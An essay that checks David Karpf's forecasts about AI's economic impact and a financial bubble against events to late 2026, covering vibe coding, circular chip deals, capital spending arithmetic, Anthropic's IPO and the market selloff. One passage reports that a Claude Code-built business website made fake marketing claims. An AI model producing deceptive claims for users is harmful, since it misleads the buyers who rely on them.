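Skeptics often cite a 2025 MIT study that found that 95% of companies' AI pilots brought little or no return. But Understanding AI pointed out that the figure applied to custom-built tools. Pilots based on general models such as ChatGPT succeeded about 40% of the time.

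None of this settles whether AI is more like the word processor or more like electricity, because both comparisons predict small effects four years after the launch of ChatGPT. Understanding AI cited the economist Paul David's account of the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but was not widespread in factories until the 1920s. Older factories drove every machine from one central shaft, and owners had to redesign the building to benefit from separate motors. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came a decade later.

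The scholarly work closest to Karpf's view, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), makes this delay its central point and argues against treating AI as something like a separate species. In slides on the paper, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products from it, and the slow process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. For example, a language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, so tests of the model do not measure whether the editor is useful.

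Karpf praised the paper, but its claim is much weaker than the one he made in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they would still be right if AI transformed the whole economy over several decades. That outcome would contradict Karpf's comparison of AI to the word processor. Even oliviahelens, who criticized the paper in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but objected that AI might still change what it means to be human.

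The word processor comparison already looks too narrow for what AI can do, since the same general-purpose models that help with documents also write software and prove theorems. As an estimate of AI's total economic effect, the comparison has not yet failed, but the evidence so far is little help in predicting whether it will. Programmers changed how they work quickly, which is a reason to doubt that AI's effects will be delayed for decades.

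### What would follow if Claude Code was as good as people said

On January 15, 2026, Karpf tried a different kind of forecast, assuming the enthusiasts were right about Claude Code and asking what would happen next. Mollick had told Claude Code to invent and build a business that would earn him $1,000 a month. It asked him three multiple-choice questions, worked for an hour and 14 minutes, and produced a working website that sold packs of 500 prompts for $39. Mollick would have needed 26 sales a month to reach his target. He suspected he would have got them, but he removed the sales link, partly because the site made fake marketing claims.

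In *What comes next, if Claude Code is as good as people say*, Karpf answered that the income could not last, because anyone could give the same instruction and there would be endless sellers and few buyers. He had not tried Claude Code, and still had not a month later. That does little to weaken his argument, which is about competition and assumes the tool is good.

He predicted that in the first month people would earn $1,000 per automated website and boast about it online, and that The New York Times and every other mainstream outlet would cover the trend. The publicity that followed was instead about "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program and letting AI write it. The Times ran an opinion piece on it by the programmer Paul Ford, and Base44, a company that sells vibe coding, bought a Super Bowl advertisement in which office workers make their own apps. Neither is evidence that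 people were earning $1,000 a month from automated websites.

In the second month, millions of nearly identical sites were supposed to appear and fill the market with sellers. There is no good count of such sites, but a smaller version of the problem did appear. Open Path's *Fueling Open Source with Vibes and Money* describes a wave of low-quality AI contributions to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change. In September, an AI agent called Hajin emailed Karpf, offering to cut a promotional clip from his podcast for $20, which would have been its first sale to a human. Karpf declined, noting that for $20 he could buy a month of Claude and make his own. The exchange is a small example of what he argued in January, though it is only one email.

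For the third month, Karpf predicted that writers at The Verge and WIRED would complain that AI was making the internet worse, and that AI's supporters would say the writers didn't get it. Such essays were common well before 2026, so this was very likely to come true. His prediction for the fourth month was more specific. He wrote that Anthropic and Google would each announce a paid agent to help users find real products among the copies. This remains unconfirmed. Both companies sell subscriptions that include agents, but a general agent that can search the web is not the filter he described.

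From the fifth month on, he expected the models to improve while their effects on institutions became more corrosive. The models did improve, but the evidence of corrosion is mixed, even in software. Hackaday reported on a preprint's argument, based partly on modeling, that vibe coding draws users away from open-source projects and makes new ones harder to start. Open Path expects the flood of bad contributions to be a short-term problem and points to competent developers who now contribute work they would never have had time for.

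Karpf also predicted who would use these tools. In February, *You Can't Make Me Vibecode* compared them to Linux, the free operating system that enthusiasts in 1999 expected everyone to adopt. Linux changed the software industry, but most people never wanted to run it themselves. When Karpf asked his students what apps they would like to make, one suggested a closet organizer, then said she would rather just download it. By contrast, Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, describes using Claude to replace a swimming log that its makers were discontinuing, and says he may never buy an app again. But he had already built a scheduling app with Claude the year before, which makes him the sort of devoted hobbyist Karpf had in mind.

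Karpf's gloomiest forecast was about research. He quoted the political scientist Henry Farrell on a study that found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while research as a whole narrowed to fewer topics. Karpf expected a flood of competent, unoriginal papers, especially in the social sciences, and a sense of crisis a decade or so later. It is too early to check that. In mathematics, a flood of papers in 2026 solved problems people had been stuck on for years, which Karpf had not described. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson rejected that complaint, but he too wanted human understanding to stay at the center of mathematics, and people still had hundreds of papers to understand.

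## The predictions about the financial bubble

In July 2025, Karpf wrote that AI was in a "massive financial bubble" and that the returns were "simply never going to recoup the investment costs". He reasoned that if AI turned out to matter about as much as the word processor, investors had paid far too much for it. But he did not expect the bubble to burst soon. Investors were still putting in large sums a year and a half after his January 2024 post about deflating hype.

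Karpf disagreed about timing with Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Zitron had argued for about two years that the bubble was about to burst, and in *AI Bubble 2027* he set out the conditions he thought would make it burst.

Karpf expected a delay for two reasons. First, he cited the old saying that a market can stay irrational longer than the people betting against it can stay solvent, and he pointed to Tesla's share price and Bitcoin's recovery as signs of how irrational the times were. Second, he thought that companies whose value rested on AI's promised future were propping up the whole stock market. Because a collapse would be a disaster for the finance industry, he expected the industry to use every trick it had to delay one.

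The saying about irrational markets fits a delay of any length, so no evidence could count against it. Karpf's other reason depends on the finance industry acting together. Investors may all want prices to stay high, but panics start because each investor does best by selling before the others.

In August 2025, after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, Karpf wrote that things would get "way more out of hand". Sam Altman had just told journalists that OpenAI would eventually spend trillions of dollars on data centers. He had also said that the company made a profit on running its models, excluding training costs, but his colleague Brad Lightcap had corrected him, saying it was "pretty close". Karpf objected that a company that breaks even on what it sells and loses billions on everything else is supposed to fail.

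Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at the time. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its rival Anthropic went public fifteen months later at about $1.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) wrote in August 2026 that people had expected the bubble to pop in 2025, but it had kept going. Karpf's predictions about timing were more accurate than Zitron's.

### Three stories about the dotcom crash

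On October 14, 2025, Karpf, in *It's Giving Enron*, described the dotcom crash as three stories that happened at the same time.

In one bubble, investors overpaid for startups. When Pets.com, an online pet shop, went public, its shares failed to jump and investors became less optimistic. Another startup raised $5 million in November 1999 and immediately spent it all on a Super Bowl advertisement. Such a company leaves nothing behind when it fails, although its idea may survive, as when Chewy later succeeded with much the same business as Pets.com.

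In another story, telecom companies such as Global Crossing laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers would pay for. They went bankrupt too, but the cable was still in the ground, and other companies bought it cheaply.

Enron's accounts were so complicated that junior bankers could not make sense of them, but their bosses, who wanted a share of the business, overruled them. The accounts were fraudulent, and Enron's collapse left mostly losses, including for people who had never chosen to invest. One of Karpf's readers recalled that the Texas teachers' pension fund lost money on Enron and suspended its cost-of-living increases.

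Altman also says that AI is in a bubble, but he means the startups, and he sees OpenAI as the company that will survive, as Amazon did. Karpf thought that for most of 2025 the data centers had looked more like the fiber-optic company Global Crossing. He found that this comparison tended not to worry people, because the fiber turned out to be so useful.

Karpf turned to the Enron comparison because of a run of enormous deals among the largest AI companies that autumn. He had been moving toward it since August, when he wrote in *The AI economy is full of financial gimmicks* that nobody could report well on the boom without thinking about how tech had become finance. His example was Thinking Machines, a startup that launched in February 2025 and was already worth $12 billion on paper. In *What kind of AI bubble are we in?*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan also found the financing the best target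 for criticism.

Karpf did not accuse anyone of fraud, but he pointed out that Enron had not looked fraudulent in 2000 either, and that the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX might never have been discovered if crypto prices had not fallen in 2022. If so, the comparison is very hard to check before a crash, because honest and dishonest deals would look much the same until then.

### The Nvidia and AMD deals

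Karpf was most troubled by a circular deal, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. He described Nvidia as investing $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. But in September 2025 the companies announced only a letter of intent, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems.

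If Nvidia invests the full $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, the cash returns to Nvidia, which reports $100 billion of sales. Nvidia also holds OpenAI shares, and OpenAI has the chips. Karpf expected that people would one day write books about how investors mistook this for $200 billion of new value when the net effect was zero.

Karpf was nearly right about the cash, since both companies end up with what they started with, except that Nvidia has paid to make the chips. But OpenAI now has the chips and Nvidia owns part of OpenAI, so in effect Nvidia has bought its stake with hardware. This could be an excellent trade if OpenAI does well, but if OpenAI fails, Nvidia will in effect have given away chips that it recorded as sales.

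Such deals also make Nvidia's revenue a less reliable guide to demand. Its revenue rose 73% in a year to $68.1 billion in the quarter reported in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The economist John Higgins suggested in the same article that there might be a bubble in companies' earnings, which is rare, since in most bubbles share prices rise faster than earnings. An investor who checks whether Nvidia's shares are expensive compared with its profits would miss a bubble of this kind.

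Karpf wrote that OpenAI would buy $78 billion of chips from AMD and get 10% of the company, "effectively offsetting the purchase". The deal, which AMD announced in October 2025, covered six gigawatts of chips. It gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, but only in stages, as OpenAI installs the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets.

The 160 million shares would be worth $78 billion only at a price of about $490 each. AMD traded at about $200 just after the announcement, which would make the shares worth $32 billion, or 41% of Karpf's figure for the purchase. So the deal included a very large discount, but the shares would cover the full cost only if AMD's share price more than doubled.

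### How large the spending is

Karpf also wrote that capital expenditure on AI (spending on lasting assets such as data centers and chips) accounted for "something like 40% of U.S. economic activity". That figure is more than ten times too high. The American economy was producing nearly $32 trillion a year in early 2026, according to *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), and 40% of that would be almost $13 trillion. Landymore cites estimates of AI infrastructure spending as high as $800 billion a year, which would be 2.5% of the American economy even if all of it were spent in the United States.

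Karpf probably confused the size of the economy with its growth. Some estimates put the AI boom's contribution at about one percentage point of American growth in 2025, according to EconoFact. If the economy grew by 2.5%, that would be 40% of the growth. That share still supports his worry, because an economy that gets so much of its growth from one kind of investment would slow sharply if the investment stopped.

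### What revenue would repay it

In the same post Karpf said he could not fathom how users paying between $0 and $20 a month would cover the cost of the data centers. Rough arithmetic shows the difficulty. If one year's spending is $800 billion, the high estimate, and half of all revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, the annual revenue needed to recover that spending depends on how long the equipment stays useful.

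| Useful life | To recover each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $267 billion | $533 billion |
| 5 years | $160 billion | $320 billion |
| 10 years | $80 billion | $160 billion |

A subscription of $20 a month brings in $240 a year. If the assets have a useful life of five years, recovering a single year's spending would take about 1.3 billion paying subscribers. If the companies kept spending $800 billion a year, they would eventually need $1.6 trillion of revenue a year, or 6.7 billion subscribers, which is most of the people on Earth. These figures exclude profit and interest, and in December 2026 an investor could get 5% a year from US government bonds.

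Karpf was right given his premise, but it left out businesses, which have paid far more than $20 a month, especially for coding tools. Landymore mentions a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month, as much as 25 million people would pay for $20 subscriptions. That was an extreme and apparently unhappy case, but business customers are the main reason that AI revenue grew so quickly. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each taking in about $19 billion a year, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026). Anthropic's $17 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year by the end of November.

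That totals $118 billion, about a fourteenth of the $1.6 trillion. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because Google, Microsoft and Meta also use their data centers to sell advertising and cloud services. The gap is still enormous, and whether "never" proves correct depends on how fast revenue grows.

Anthropic's ability to meet its spending commitments depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that the company's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the current rate. If Anthropic had to pay this evenly over, for illustration, five years, it would owe $179 billion a year. Its annual revenue would pass that level in nine months if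 it grew 47% a quarter, but would take almost three years at 10% a quarter. Anthropic would also have other costs to pay.

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, read the company's earlier registration statement and were impressed by the growth, but they thought the spending commitments still made the valuation look like a bubble. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, mocked a Financial Times calculator that valued Anthropic by multiplying its expected revenue by a number of the reader's choice. With revenue of $300 billion and a multiple of five, the calculator would value the company at $1.5 trillion, even if its costs were also $300 billion and it earned nothing. Baker was right that revenue alone cannot justify a price, though his cost figure was hypothetical and well above what the commitments imply over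 five years.

### Whether chips last as fiber did

The table also shows why the Global Crossing story may be less comforting for AI than it was for the internet. A company that bought fiber-optic cable cheaply after the crash could wait for demand to catch up because cable stays useful for decades, but chips become outdated much sooner.

How much sooner is in dispute. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, when Nvidia's product cycle was only two or three years. Nvidia replied that its customers spread the cost over four to six years because the chips lasted that long, and that its chips from 2020 were still in heavy use.

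The shortage of computing power in 2026 supports Nvidia's side of the argument, since even an old chip is worth running when customers are waiting. But the shortage is evidence of what old chips are worth in a boom, and in a crash their owners would have to compete with owners of newer chips that do the same work with less electricity. Buildings and power connections would keep their value better than the chips.

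### Demand at the full price

Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork, took the shortage as evidence against the skeptics, who had said there would never be enough demand for all the data centers. Now the companies could not keep up with demand. Newton thought AI resembled the railroads, which went through overbuilding and crashes as they transformed the economy.

Karpf replied on May 4, 2026, in *What Sort of AI Bubble Are We In?* He still thought AI was more real than crypto, and he expected useful products to survive a crash. But he thought broadband was a better comparison than the railroads, because broadband changed the economy less. He also cited the 2008 housing crisis, which nearly brought down the world economy even though houses are obviously valuable, because banks had created so much debt based on them. On this view, the risk depends on how valuable AI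 is compared with how much its builders have borrowed.

Karpf's main argument was that AI companies sell computing below cost, show investors the soaring demand, and use it to raise money for more data centers. He added that this gives them little reason to make their models cheaper to run. One of his students had used Claude Code, as part of a $20 subscription, to make flash cards for a biology exam. Neither of them knew what the computing had cost Anthropic, but the student would have written the cards by hand if it had cost him $500. Karpf predicted that the crash would come when customers had to pay the full price and everyone learned what AI was worth to them.

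This argument was better and more cautious than the one about $20 subscriptions. He had written in 2025 that returns would never cover the costs, but he now allowed that the product might be so valuable that the world economy "roars forward" even as a few companies go bankrupt.

He overstated the subsidy, though, at least for Anthropic. He wrote that users paid for "practically none" of the computing, but Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million, spending about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. His student may well have paid less than the computing cost, but other customers paid for most of Anthropic's expenses.

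The description fits OpenAI much better. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

Some customers also appear to be resisting higher bills. DSHR's Blog argued in July that AI companies could no longer afford their subsidies. Landymore reports that many businesses have set tighter spending limits or moved some of their work to cheaper Chinese models. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue hardly changed in October and November and was nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that demand for AI as a whole is reaching a limit, because OpenAI could also be losing customers to a rival.

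### The prediction of bailouts

Karpf wrote in *It's Giving Enron* that bailouts were much more likely than prosecutions when the collapse came, because venture capitalists had so much influence over the Trump administration. A few weeks later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of the government "backstopping" the financing of AI infrastructure. According to TechStory, she and Altman then said she had misspoken and that OpenAI did not want a bailout. But the company had lobbied to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturers to AI data centers, and the government had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.

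Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats remarks like Friar's as the quiet start of a campaign for bailouts. It also gives reasons to doubt that the campaign would succeed, since the bailouts after 2008 were unpopular with voters of both parties and many communities already oppose data centers. Karpf predicted a rescue after a collapse, and a tax credit for building is a subsidy rather than a rescue, so his prediction remains untested.

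### The selloff of autumn 2026

AI shares rallied in the summer of 2026, and then investors began to sell. Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than expected. By November 9, AI-linked stocks and bonds had been the worst performers in several weeks of losses, according to *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (Scherer, 2026). A week later, the research firm Capital Economics judged that the AI stock boom was in its final stages, according to *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

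Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. They rose from an offer price of $83 to more than $111, then fell back to near $83 by the next afternoon. That day the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost the last of its gains for the year, and the broader S&P 500 was on its longest losing streak since 2020, according to Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now*.

Some economists think the AI bubble is ending. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a study from the University of Cambridge and London Business School put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%, slightly above its figure of 94% for the period before the dotcom crash. The economists used a language model to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. They acknowledge that the press warns of bubbles far too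 often. Their index also estimates only whether there is a bubble, not when it will burst.

On December 4 the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, reached its lowest price in more than three years. The news about OpenAI's revenue was only one cause. Semafor had reported that Nvidia would miss the deadline for its quarterly report, a day after senators questioned its chief executive about chips reaching China. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

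Most of the losses were in AI stocks. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, the Associated Press reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In the dotcom crash, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value over two and a half years. On December 4, 2026, it closed at 24,187, about 4% higher than at the start of the year.
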